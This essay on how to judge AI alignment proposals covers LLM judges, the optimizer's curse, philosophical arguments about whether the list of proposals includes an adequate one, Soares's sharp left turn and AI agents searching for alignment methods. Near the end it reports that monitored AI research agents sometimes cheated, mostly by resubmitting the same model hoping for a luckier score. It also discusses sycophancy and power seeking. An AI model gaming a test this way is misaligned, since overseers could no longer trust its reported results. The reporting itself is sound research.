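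Both studies used an experiment, rather than an expert's impression, to determine which idea was better. Researchers who can run such a test on two alignment proposals should generally trust its result over anyone's ranking. However, Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, which they distinguish from problems such as supervising systems on work that people can't check. Several of the seven leading proposals are attempts to solve the second kind of problem.

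### Judging whether a plan is sound

A judge can also give an absolute verdict. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell if a machine-learning study is sound, meaning that the planned experiments could properly test its hypothesis. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and used a model to extract the plan from each without its results. They then labelled 641 plans as sound and 458 as weak, based on reviewers' soundness scores.

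With a standard prompt, twelve models passed an average of 91.8% of the sound plans and 74.0% of the weak ones, so a pass was very weak evidence that a plan was sound. About 58% of all the plans were sound, and at these average rates, about 63% of those that passed would be. If only one plan in ten were sound, a pass would raise the chance that a plan was sound from 10% to 12%.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong. False passes fell to 19.9%, but the models recognised only 36.2% of the sound plans. GPT-5.4 rejected every plan. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, rejecting 72% of the weak plans and passing 66% of the sound ones. For most of the models, though, the strict prompt mainly replaced false passes with false rejections.

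The reviewers had read the full papers, so some of their complaints may have concerned results that the models never saw. To check this, twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the plans from the same material the models had. The models still passed 64.8% of the plans these researchers considered unsound. The models therefore seem too optimistic, although how much depends on whose judgment counts as correct.

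The SoundnessBench result may not hold for newer models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models and found that 44% had largely disappeared in newer ones. The models in SoundnessBench go up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. But three of the 50 findings had grown stronger, and one of these was that models give more praise to whatever the user prefers, so researchers who ask a model to assess a proposal they favour should probably not reveal their preference.

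Soundness is also a much lower bar than adequacy. A well-designed experiment on debate may show that debate fails. If a judge often can't tell whether an experiment would test a method properly, there is little reason to trust that judge's opinion that the method will keep an advanced system safe.

### Why the winner usually scores too high

Even if the judges' scores are correct on average, the highest score will tend to be too high. The winning proposal typically comes first partly because it is good and partly because the judges happened to overestimate it. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

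In an illustrative list of ten proposals, true merit follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Judges score each proposal with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. A proposal is adequate if its true merit is at least 2, as it is for about 2.3% of proposals. The list's coverage, the chance that it contains at least one adequate proposal, is therefore 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%.

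Merit and error both contribute to the spread of the scores, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's average score is therefore 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2, which is a pass if taken at face value.

But only half of the variation in scores comes from differences in merit, so on average half of the winner's lead over the mean reflects merit. Its expected true merit is about 1.1, and the judges have overrated it by about the same amount.

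Given a score of 2.2, the winner's true merit has a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.71. To be adequate, the winner must be about 1.3 standard deviations better than expected, which has a probability of roughly 10%. Averaged over all the scores a winner might receive, the probability is about 13%, because the occasional very high score raises the average more than the low ones lower it. Dividing this by the coverage of 21% gives the ranking a hit rate of about 65%.

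The next table varies the size of the error. Its second column gives the chance that two judges with independent errors prefer the same proposal in a randomly chosen pair. That chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true merit.

| Standard deviation of error | Two judges agree on a pair | Winner's average score | Winner's average true merit | Chance that the winner is adequate |
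|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 18% |
| 1 | 67% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 13% |
| 2 | 56% | 3.4 | 0.7 | 8% |
| 3 | 53% | 4.9 | 0.5 | 6% |

As the judging gets less accurate, the winning proposal's score rises while its actual quality falls. If nobody knows how large the errors are, a high top score may therefore be a sign of careless assessment. Even perfect judges can't do better than the list's coverage of 21%.

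These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how the merits of alignment proposals are distributed and the threshold of 2 is arbitrary. The agreement rates give some idea of where real judges might fall. The 53% that TASTE recorded before discussion matches the last row, and the 68% for confident judgments after discussion is close to the middle row. The comparison is only rough, because those researchers were judging small projects, often three written for the same question, and may have shared some of their errors.

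Several judges can reduce the problem by averaging their scores. If four judges make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their average score has a standard deviation of 0.5, which would raise the winner's chance of being adequate from 13% to 18%. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all four make. If the whole field overestimates how well human feedback will work on superhuman systems, adding more judges from the field won't reveal it.

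A judge can also correct the winning score by moving it towards the average merit of proposals in general. In the original example, the average is 0 and the judge keeps half of the difference between the score and the average, so a score of 2.2 becomes 1.1. But the judge has to learn the average from something other than the ranking. If the average were −1 instead, the chance that the winner is adequate would drop from 13% to about 1%.

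The correction can change the order when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose that researchers have studied debate for years and score it at 1.5, with an error of 0.5, while a new, little-examined proposal scores 3, with an error of 2. With the same average merit of 0, the corrected scores are 1.2 for debate and 0.6 for the new proposal, which puts debate ahead. Yet the new proposal has about a 6% chance of reaching 2, compared with about 4% for debate, because its merit is much more uncertain. When the standard is well above what any candidate is expected to reach, a poorly understood proposal may be more likely to meet it than one with higher expected merit, though neither proposal in this example is likely enough to meet it to be relied on.

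Researchers can avoid the selection effect by having the winner scored again by people who don't know its first score and whose errors are independent, because the new score played no part in choosing the winner. In the original example, the second score would average about 1.1, and the drop would show how much the first score had overstated the proposal's quality. If the second score were also 2.2, the chance that the proposal is adequate would rise from 10% to about 18%. To judge adequacy with much more confidence, researchers would need evidence with smaller errors than expert opinion, such as the results of a test with a fixed standard.

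## Judging whether an adequate proposal is on the list

A list's coverage limits what even perfect judges can achieve. To estimate the coverage of a real list, we need some idea of how good its authors are at thinking of proposals that work.

Philosophers call this kind of advantage privilege. Ladyman and colleagues define it as being "predisposed to hit upon the right hypothesis" and so including it among the hypotheses we consider. A privilege argument gives a reason to think a particular group of people has this advantage.

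### Instinct and training

Peirce thought that people have an instinct for guessing right. Any observation has countless possible explanations, and he doubted that scientists could have found so many good theories by luck. In a later version of the argument, this instinct comes from evolution, because our ancestors survived partly by working out what was happening around them and passed on minds that tend to think of the right explanations.

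Van Fraassen replied that natural selection preserves only traits that have helped creatures survive so far, whereas a new theory has to succeed in the future. The reply seems right for subjects far from everyday life. Our ancestors would have benefited from a talent for guessing where a predator was hiding, but not from one for guessing the structure of atoms.

Researchers' training could give them an advantage that evolution doesn't. Stein and Lipton, in *Where Guesses Come From*, accept that heuristics (rules of thumb) direct much of how people generate hypotheses, so the process isn't random. Machine-learning researchers, for example, know from experience which kinds of training data tend to fix which kinds of fault. That should help them think of good fixes for faults they can observe. But they gained this experience on systems whose work people could mostly check, and it may mislead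 them about systems whose work people can't check.

### Background knowledge

The philosopher Stathis Psillos bases privilege on what scientists already know. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, breaks Psillos's argument into three premises: scientists choose theories in light of background knowledge, that knowledge narrows the possible explanations to a few that fit it, and the background knowledge is true, so the best of the few is true as well.

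Psillos's example is the physicist Augustin Fresnel, who was trying to explain how polarized light interferes. Fresnel was choosing between waves that vibrate only across their direction of travel and waves that also vibrate along it. Physicists had by then come to accept that light is a wave, and this background knowledge had already excluded nearly every other explanation.

But the same assumption would have excluded Einstein's later proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy, which Iranzo gives as a counterexample. Iranzo also argues that Psillos only moves the problem back a step. Scientists also had to choose their background theories from a list, which they had narrowed using older background theories. At every stage we can ask why the list should have included the true theory.

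Ladyman and colleagues similarly object that the best-known arguments for believing that accepted theories are true themselves use inference to the best explanation, so they can't be used to defend it. Psillos admits that the appeal to background knowledge seems circular, but thinks van Fraassen must make such an appeal too. Van Fraassen holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories that fit everything anyone could observe. Someone who believes that the best available theory is empirically adequate must also assume that the list contains such a theory.

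Ladyman and colleagues answer that it takes much less privilege to come up with a theory that fits all the observations than to come up with a true one, because any number of competing theories could fit the observations but only one can be true.

Alignment researchers benefit from the same difference, since several proposals may be adequate. But this helps only if at least one of them is achievable, which isn't guaranteed.

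Psillos's argument also works better for some systems than for others. Developers have trained several generations of language models and know a lot about how these models respond to training, so their lists of fixes for familiar faults probably contain some good ones. For much more capable systems, the relevant background knowledge would include how a system's goals change as its abilities grow, and researchers disagree about that.

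The existence of endless proposals that nobody has thought of also doesn't show that coverage is low. Van Fraassen once made a similar argument that any given theory is very unlikely to be true, because it probably has infinitely many unknown rivals that explain the evidence equally well, and at most one of them is true. In the 1997 reply, Ladyman, van Fraassen and their co-authors concede that this "overplays his hand", because it gives no argument that the rivals exist. They claim instead that such rivals may exist, which they think is enough to make belief in the theory unwarranted. The original argument is weaker still for proposals, because more than one can be adequate.

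### Lipton's argument from reliable ranking

Lipton tries to derive privilege from something critics already grant, that scientists are good at ranking the theories they have. Dellsén lays out the argument as follows:

1. Scientists rank theories reliably.
2. If scientists rank theories reliably, their background theories are mostly true, or nearly so.
3. If their background theories are mostly true, or nearly so, scientists generally think of theories that are close to the truth.
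4. Therefore, scientists generally think of theories that are close to the truth.

Lipton supports the second premise by pointing out that false background theories would distort the ranking and sometimes put an improbable theory ahead of a probable one. The third premise relies on the history of the background theories. Somebody first had to think of each one, and scientists then ranked it above its rivals. If most of them are true, scientists must have been good at thinking of true theories.

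If the argument worked for alignment, a good record of ranking proposals would be evidence of high coverage. But Dellsén objects that the argument depends on two meanings of "reliable". A scientist may reliably rank higher the theory that the available evidence supports better, or the theory that is in fact closer to the truth.

The theory best supported by the available evidence can be further from the truth than a rival, as happened with continental drift. In the early twentieth century, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. Most geologists thought they were fixed, and the evidence then available arguably supported them, partly because it indicated that continents could not move as fast as Wegener's theory required. In the 1950s and 1960s, new evidence, some of it from the ocean floor, favored the view that continents move.

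If "reliable" refers to the evidence, the first premise is plausible but the second is false, because people can correctly weigh misleading evidence against false background assumptions. If it refers to the truth, the second premise is plausible but the first is not, because scientists can see which theory is more accurate only through the evidence. In later work, Dellsén compares the scientist to a logician who reasons flawlessly from false premises.

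Dellsén also questions the third premise, which assumes that scientists arrived at their background theories by inference to the best explanation. A critic of that kind of inference need not accept this assumption.

Iranzo adds that a ranking can be right by luck. Scientists often have only two or three serious theories to compare, so a guess would put the best one first half or a third of the time. This is a good reason not to infer much from one success, but luck doesn't explain a long record of successes. The chance of guessing correctly between two theories ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand.

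For alignment, even the first premise is doubtful, since experienced researchers in the TASTE study often disagreed about which research plan was better. Lipton's link between ranking theories and thinking of them still matters, because a false background belief can damage both. If researchers wrongly believe that good behaviour in training will continue as systems become more capable, they will tend to think of proposals that depend on this, and they will also rank them too high.

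### What the history of science suggests

Scientists have often failed to think of the theory that later replaced theirs. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and heredity is one of the main examples. As Dellsén recounts, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a different false theory of how parents pass on traits. Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton's chromosome theory arguably explains heredity better than all three, but nobody formulated it until the early twentieth century.

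The main reply is that science has improved. Michael Devitt, for instance, argues that better methods make today's scientists less likely to repeat their predecessors' failures. Stanford answers that modern science may be worse at finding radical alternatives, because peer review and large shared projects encourage researchers to stay close to accepted ideas. Both could be right, since scientists may test theories better than they used to while considering a narrower range of them.

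Other philosophers reply that replaced theories were often partly right and their successors kept the parts that worked. This is less comforting for alignment, because a nearly true theory can be very useful, but a proposal that nearly meets a safety standard still fails it. Researchers may be able to reuse parts of the failed proposal.

In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), the philosopher Richard Dawid argues that if theories of a certain kind have tended to succeed in a field, a new theory of that kind is more likely to succeed. He calls this the meta-inductive argument. Unlike the appeals to instinct and background knowledge, it starts with results that anyone can check.

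Alignment researchers have had the most success with language models, which developers have taught to follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests. That is some reason to expect the same researchers to find methods that work on the next, slightly better models. How far this success will extend beyond those models depends on whether more capable systems respond to training in roughly the same way, and the best-known criticism of the field's proposals is that such systems won't.

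### Soares's case against the list in 2022

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed about a dozen plans and concluded that nearly all of them failed to address the central problem. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to extend far beyond what it was trained on, and that its alignment will not extend with them. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and models it on human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have children, but once they were intelligent enough, they invented birth control.

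The argument's two main premises are that an adequate plan must keep a system aimed at what its developers intended throughout this change, and that almost none of the plans tries to do that. If both are true, nearly every plan on the list is inadequate for the same reason.

One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were planning to deceive anyone. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds. Truth is harder to define than diamond. Another plan was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares thinks the second system might stop understanding the first just as the first system's abilities grew rapidly. If it kept up, developers would need a way to keep it honest too.

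Soares rejects the list with a few exceptions. The main one is John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which starts from the idea that different minds may form the same basic concepts because of how the world is organised. If so, people might be able to identify those concepts inside an AI system. Soares also exempts a few other researchers who study the basic nature of minds, and would welcome more ambitious work on how models work internally. But Soares doesn't expect the work on natural abstractions to succeed, and says the basic research on minds could take a century to yield enough understanding at its recent pace.

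The pessimism is partly about how few agendas there are. Soares writes that a hundred largely unrelated agendas of this kind might put the odds in our favour, even if each one looked unlikely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, with five agendas, and about 87% with a hundred.

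Soares imagines other researchers making most of the replies in the post, and warns that he may misrepresent them. One reply is that no one oversaw human evolution to keep people aimed at having children, whereas developers will look for signs of misalignment and train against them. Another is that every training step teaches a system both how to do things and what to aim for, so the two should improve together. Soares answers that many new abilities will come from outside training, just as people get many of theirs from culture and textbooks instead of genes. The more of a system's abilities come from training that developers control, the weaker his argument becomes.

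Stuart Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman also gave real replies. Armstrong wants a system to update its goals whenever its model of the world changes, and was testing this on image classifiers. If every smiling face in the training data also has the word "happy" written on it, the classifier should detect that the labels could refer to either feature and prompt people to say which one they mean. Gorman agrees that abilities generalise more easily than values, but argues that researchers need a smaller version of the problem to study now, and hopes that some of the methods will carry over. Soares thinks asking about ambiguous cases is a useful precaution but doesn't address the central difficulty.

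Neither these replies nor good behaviour from today's models settles whether the sharp left turn will happen. Soares's view doesn't imply that we would get much more warning before the turn, so the good behaviour fits both sides equally well and shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Belief in the turn therefore has to rest mainly on general arguments about intelligence and training.

Someone unsure whether Soares is right can estimate coverage by averaging over both possibilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Soares is right, and that coverage is 5% if so and 70% if not. Overall coverage is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.70, or about 38%. Even if the list were certain to contain an adequate proposal when Soares is wrong, a person would have to be about 95% sure that Soares is wrong for overall coverage to reach 95%.

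### How the list has changed

Soares judged the plans of 2022, and the list has changed a great deal since. According to one researcher's 2026 retrospective, most people in the field in mid-2022 had not yet started to think specifically about aligning language models. Four of the seven representative proposals described at the start appeared after Soares's post: learning from AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization, representation engineering and Scientist AI.

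This is good news for anyone who thinks the field can find new proposals, but it also means a list that looked reasonably complete in 2022 lacked more than half of the methods reviewers chose as representative three years later. Today's list may have similar gaps. The four new entries also don't necessarily answer Soares, who could ask how Scientist AI would stay honest through a sharp left turn, just as with the plan for truthful AI.

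The retrospective is more hopeful than Soares. Its author thinks that safety work in most fields means adding many layers of precaution, and doubts that alignment depends on one missing insight. On that view, much of the work done so far will still be useful for more capable systems. The author guesses that the job is 10% to 20% done, but doesn't expect the field to finish in time at its present rate. These rough personal estimates imply low coverage for the most capable systems if the standard includes the deadline.

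The author also questions whether an alignment method must be too clever for the system to understand. People can know how evolution uses hormones to attach them to their families and still be happy to stay attached, as the author is. But the author admits to only a weak attachment to reproductive success. The example therefore partly supports Soares, because the feelings have survived better than the goal they served in evolution.

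### When AI agents add to the list

An August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues provides some direct evidence about human lists. The 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, all of them in small open models. The study scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between a model's original results and perfect ones. A method got zero if it failed to improve even one of the benchmarks for that failure, or if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

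For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero. The human lists therefore contained an adequate method for only four of the seven, even by the very low standard of improving every benchmark a little without doing other damage. The AI agents found a method that met this standard for all ten failures, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven that allowed a comparison.

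This doesn't show that the agents' ideas were better on average. Each team of five agents had about 150 scored attempts per failure and could learn from its results, while the researchers had about four ideas per failure and no chance to revise them. If every idea, human or AI, were equally likely to be the best, the best of 154 would come from the agents 97% of the time, and the agents would win all seven comparisons about 83% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

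Averages can also make the human list look worse than it was, because whether a list contains an adequate proposal depends on its best entry. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' methods closed 20% on average. But it also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, so at least one of the six was evidently much better than the rest.

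The agents also relied on human work, since they read a survey of the published research before proposing anything. In a test on sycophancy, removing that survey reduced the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, although each condition was run only once. The agents already had the ideas in the literature, which may be why starting from a researcher's new idea didn't help them. The study is therefore weak evidence against the privilege of researchers as a field, but better evidence that a few researchers working for a day will miss good methods that a longer search would find.

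Such a search is now cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher, and the teams of agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long costs about $130, excluding training hardware, while eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200.

An earlier project, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had a similar result for weak-to-strong generalization. On a dataset of chats, their agents closed 97% of the gap between a weakly supervised model and one trained on correct labels. According to Anthropic, this took 800 hours of agents' work and cost about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also say the field has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them.

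A longer list isn't necessarily more varied. In the August study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. Of the methods for reducing power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues could make the agents explore more widely by rejecting proposals that another model rated too familiar. In a separate behavioural audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

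### Why hard-to-measure failures are different

The agents could use 150 attempts because they had benchmarks to check which ones worked. For all ten failures, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the agents had not just learned to pass particular tests. Where no good test exists, a longer list may still contain an adequate method, but finding it is much harder.

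Under the assumptions of the earlier ten-proposal example, increasing the list to 150 independent proposals raises coverage from 21% to 97%. The table gives the chance that the top-ranked proposal is adequate.

| Accuracy of the judging | Best of 10 | Best of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 21% | 97% |
| Standard deviation of error 1 | 13% | 43% |
| Standard deviation of error 3 | 6% | 11% |

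The longer list nearly solves the problem if the test is perfect. When judging is very inaccurate, people will choose an adequate proposal only about one time in nine, even though the list almost certainly contains one. The figures for 150 proposals are also optimistic, because real proposals share ideas, so they are not independent.

Chen and colleagues describe several reasons an important failure might lack a good test. It may be so rare or so new that nobody has built a benchmark for it. Other failures may appear only when a system works for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. In the study, by contrast, the agents needed only about 30 minutes of training per attempt. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable.

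Agents may exploit a weak test as well. Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. One of these reruns reached the top three in its ranking. When people have to judge proposals by reading them, a mistaken but persuasive one could also reach the top, and there might be no benchmark to expose the mistake.

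## Ruling out rivals and searching for better ones

Supporters of a proposal can also argue for it by ruling out the other proposals on the list, or by searching for better ones and finding none. Either method can give a scientific theory real support. Both give an alignment proposal less support, and a failed search may even count against it.

### What elimination leaves behind

The first method, which philosophers call eliminative reasoning, is to list every possibility, rule out all but one, and accept the one that remains. As Sherlock Holmes put it, once we have eliminated the impossible, "whatever remains, however improbable, must be the truth".

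If the list of candidates is complete and all but one are correctly eliminated, the remaining one must be true. But scientists can rarely list every candidate, so a careful reasoner adds a catch-all, the possibility that the answer is something nobody has listed.

If four named theories and a catch-all each start at a probability of 0.2, ruling out three of the theories raises the fourth to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.5. Without the catch-all, the fourth would be certain. The catch-all also rises to 0.5, because evidence against the other three theories doesn't favour the fourth over something nobody has thought of. To reach 0.95, the fourth theory would have to start out 19 times as probable as the catch-all.

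Evidence seldom rules out a theory completely. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) combines Karl Popper's view of science, in which criticism eliminates theories, with probability theory. It describes scientists as dropping a theory when its support collapses relative to better alternatives, not after a single bad result. Incomplete elimination changes the survivor's probability less than ignoring the catch-all does. If the evidence cuts the three rivals to a twentieth of their original weight instead of to zero, the survivor's probability is 0.2 / 0.43, or 47%, close to the 50% it would have after perfect elimination. If researchers ignore the catch-all and divide the probability among only the named theories, the survivor gets 0.2 / 0.23, or 87%.

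The same paper treats a hypothesis and its supporting assumptions as one package. For alignment, a failed experiment on debate therefore counts against debate with the judges, training procedure and questions used in that experiment. Another version of debate may still work, so it is easier to rule out a specific proposal than the whole agenda.

The astronomer Jaan Einasto has quoted Holmes in support of dark matter, an unseen kind of matter that interacts only through gravity. *Dark Matter* (2024) objects that this argument would require showing that all theories that modify the law of gravity are impossible. Nobody seems to have shown this, and it isn't clear what showing it would involve.

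The paper also points out that experiments can rule out only candidates that make testable predictions, so a candidate may survive because nobody can test it. Learning from human feedback has a long list of known faults, partly because developers use it in products that millions of people try to break. Scientist AI has a much shorter list, but it lacks a finished algorithm for preparing its training data, so nobody has been able to test the whole method.

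Researchers can sometimes shrink the catch-all by ruling out whole kinds of rivals at once. Davey borrows an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, in which a detective rules out every suspect over six feet tall without examining each one. The physicist Jean Perrin did something similar for Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Any cause outside the liquid would have made the particles move in a coordinated pattern. Perrin found only uncoordinated motion, which counted against external causes, including those nobody had imagined.

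### When "none works" also survives

Unlike theories, proposals may all fail, including those that nobody has thought of, and ruling out rivals makes this more probable too.

The next table assumes that at most one proposal can be adequate, which favors eliminative reasoning. It assigns the same probability to each of four named proposals being adequate, to some unlisted proposal being adequate, and to none being adequate.

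| Rivals ruled out | Chance that a remaining theory is true | Chance that a remaining proposal is adequate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Two | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Three | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The gap widens if failure is more probable to begin with. Suppose "none works" has a probability of 0.5 and the other five possibilities have 0.1 each. Ruling out three proposals then raises the fourth from 0.1 to 0.14 and "none works" from 0.5 to 0.71, so the fourth proposal is somewhat more promising but the overall situation is much worse.

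In practice several proposals may be adequate at once, and then the survivor may gain nothing or even lose.

### Support from the weaknesses of rivals

Eliminative reasoning may be more common than it looks. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton examines famous scientific cases of inference to the best explanation to find out what makes a good explanation credible. In each case, he finds that support for the favored explanation came mainly from its competitors' weaknesses.

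Norton describes two weaknesses a rival can have. The evidence may contradict it, or it may need further assumptions that no evidence supports, which Norton calls an evidential debt. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity predicts a small, previously unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, about 45 arcseconds a century, without any special hypothesis. A rival explanation could match this only by taking on an evidential debt. Norton adds that if scientists could have found evidence for the extra assumptions, the rival would have been perfectly admissible.

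This gives a reason to prefer one theory to another. To accept the preferred theory, scientists also have to assume that no other theory would do better, which Norton calls the fragile step. Background knowledge may justify this assumption by showing that the list of candidates is complete. More often, scientists assume, without saying so, that theorists have been inventive enough to think of every credible candidate.

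Norton thinks everyday examples make ruling out rival explanations look too easy. When we see bootprints in fresh snow, or a broken lock and missing valuables, we hardly need to consider any explanation but the obvious one. In scientific cases, showing that no other explanation is likely to succeed takes most of the effort, and alignment is much more like the scientific cases.

An alignment proposal can fail a relevant test, or it can depend on an untested assumption. Most arguments between supporters of different agendas seem to be about untested assumptions. For example, a supporter of debate can point out that learning from human feedback needs raters who can recognise good behaviour, which may be impossible when a system's work is too advanced for them. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't support debate's own untested assumption that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. Later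 research may also supply the missing evidence, so a proposal that researchers reject only because its assumptions are untested should be easy to bring back.

### The no-alternatives argument

Searching for better rivals might seem to address Norton's fragile step. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) set out the conditions under which a failed search supports a theory. They had in mind fields such as string theory, which tries to describe all the forces of nature in a single theory and whose distinctive predictions are far beyond the reach of present experiments.

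The basic idea is simple. If scientists look hard for an alternative to their theory and don't find one, there are probably few to find. And if few theories can account for the data, the one that scientists have is more likely to be right. The formal version uses four variables:

- T is the claim that the theory fits all past and future observations.
- F is the fact that scientists have searched and found no alternative that meets the same theoretical constraints, explains the same data and predicts the outcomes of certain experiments.
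- Y is the number of such alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has found them.
- D is the difficulty of finding one, which covers the problem itself, the scientists' ability and their tools.

Y affects both T and F, while D affects only F. The argument needs five assumptions:

1. For someone who already knows Y, the failed search is no further evidence about T.
2. D and Y are independent.
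3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make T more likely.
5. There are two numbers of alternatives, both possible, for which the larger number makes T less likely and, at some level of difficulty, makes a failed search less likely.

From these it follows that P(T given F) is greater than P(T), so the failed search supports the theory. Let y be the probability of a given number of alternatives, t the chance that T is true with that number, and f the chance of a failed search with that number, averaged over levels of difficulty. Then

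P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = the sum, over all pairs of numbers i < k, of yᵢ × yₖ × (tᵢ − tₖ) × (fᵢ − fₖ)

The fourth assumption ensures that the first bracket is never negative, and the third does the same for the second bracket. The fifth makes at least one product positive, so the sum is positive. T and F therefore occur together more often than they would by chance.

A second theorem shows that the argument still works when there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as one is not certain that there are. Dawid and colleagues keep the count down by treating theories with identical predictions as one theory and by not counting a small parameter change as a new theory.

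They illustrate this reasoning with the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some fundamental particles have mass. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that nothing else could account for the data, and expected to see signs of it at the Large Hadron Collider. But they did not particularly trust any detailed model of how it worked. Similarly, an alignment researcher could be confident that people will need AI's help to supervise advanced AI, and still have no idea whether debate is an adequate way to provide it.

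### How much support it gives

The theorem guarantees that a failed search raises the theory's probability, but Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the increase could be negligible. For instance, suppose "few" and "many" alternatives are equally likely, and the theory's chance of being right is 0.5 with few and 0.1 with many. If a search fails 80% of the time with few alternatives and 79% with many, all five assumptions can hold, but a failed search raises the theory's probability only from 0.300 to 0.301.

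Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the starting probabilities needed for a significant increase are plausible in a successful research field, which ties the argument to the field's track record. Dawid and colleagues had already suggested basing beliefs about the number of alternatives on how similar theories had fared. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* explains that the theory's own data can't provide this basis because they would support any undiscovered alternative just as well.

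According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), the argument provides significant support only when combined with at least one other argument. One such argument appeals to the field's record of success, and the other to the theory having explained more than its inventors expected. Alignment researchers have some record with current language models but almost none with systems more capable than people, where they most need to know whether the list is complete.

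Even a substantial increase in a theory's probability may leave it far from reliable. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, complains that philosophers use "confirm" for any evidence in a theory's favour, however weak, while most people take it to mean evidence strong enough to rely on. People trust their lives to Newtonian mechanics, but Rovelli says no sensible person would trust theirs to a prediction of string theory. Yet he reports that the string theorist Joe Polchinski put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%.

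Rovelli works on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, so he is hardly a neutral judge. But the distinction matters for alignment, because a developer who relies on a proposal when deploying a powerful system is trusting people's lives to that proposal. Rovelli also credits much of the success of Western medicine to checking statistically whether treatments work instead of trusting arguments that they should.

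### Are there ever no alternatives?

Rovelli also objects that any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions. Supporters of string theory and supporters of loop quantum gravity each call their own theory the only game in town. Each group can be right given its own assumptions about what a theory of quantum gravity must be like, but those assumptions may be wrong.

Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, goes further and denies that the premise is ever true. On this view, whenever scientists seem to have only one candidate, they have already filtered out the others. They may have defined the problem so narrowly that only one theory qualifies, or dismissed rivals that nobody has developed enough to compare fairly. The failed search then adds nothing to their reasons for the filtering, so we should examine those reasons.

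Oriti's claim that this is always so seems hard to establish, but the pattern is easy to imagine in alignment. A developer may consider only methods that leave a system as capable as its competitors and nearly as cheap. If only one proposal remains, the developer can conclude only that no known alternative meets those requirements. Someone with different constraints might accept a slower system, a narrower one or a delay.

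Using the argument can also make its premise come true. Oriti worries that when scientists hear that a theory has no rivals, they become less likely to develop any, and the lack of rivals then looks like further evidence that none exist. If every major developer relied on the same alignment method and hired people to improve it, its rivals would stay underdeveloped whether or not they could have worked.

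### When the problem is simply hard

Dawid and colleagues themselves point out that a failed search is evidence that there are few alternatives, but also that the problem is too difficult for the people searching. It may support the second conclusion more strongly.

In this example with invented figures, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the alternatives are equally likely to be few or many. The table gives the chance that a search fails.

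| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Few alternatives | 65% | 95% |
| Many alternatives | 5% | 75% |

A failed search raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 71%, and the probability that there are few alternatives from 50% to 67%. If the theory's chance of being right is again 50% with few alternatives and 10% with many, its overall probability rises only from 30% to 37%.

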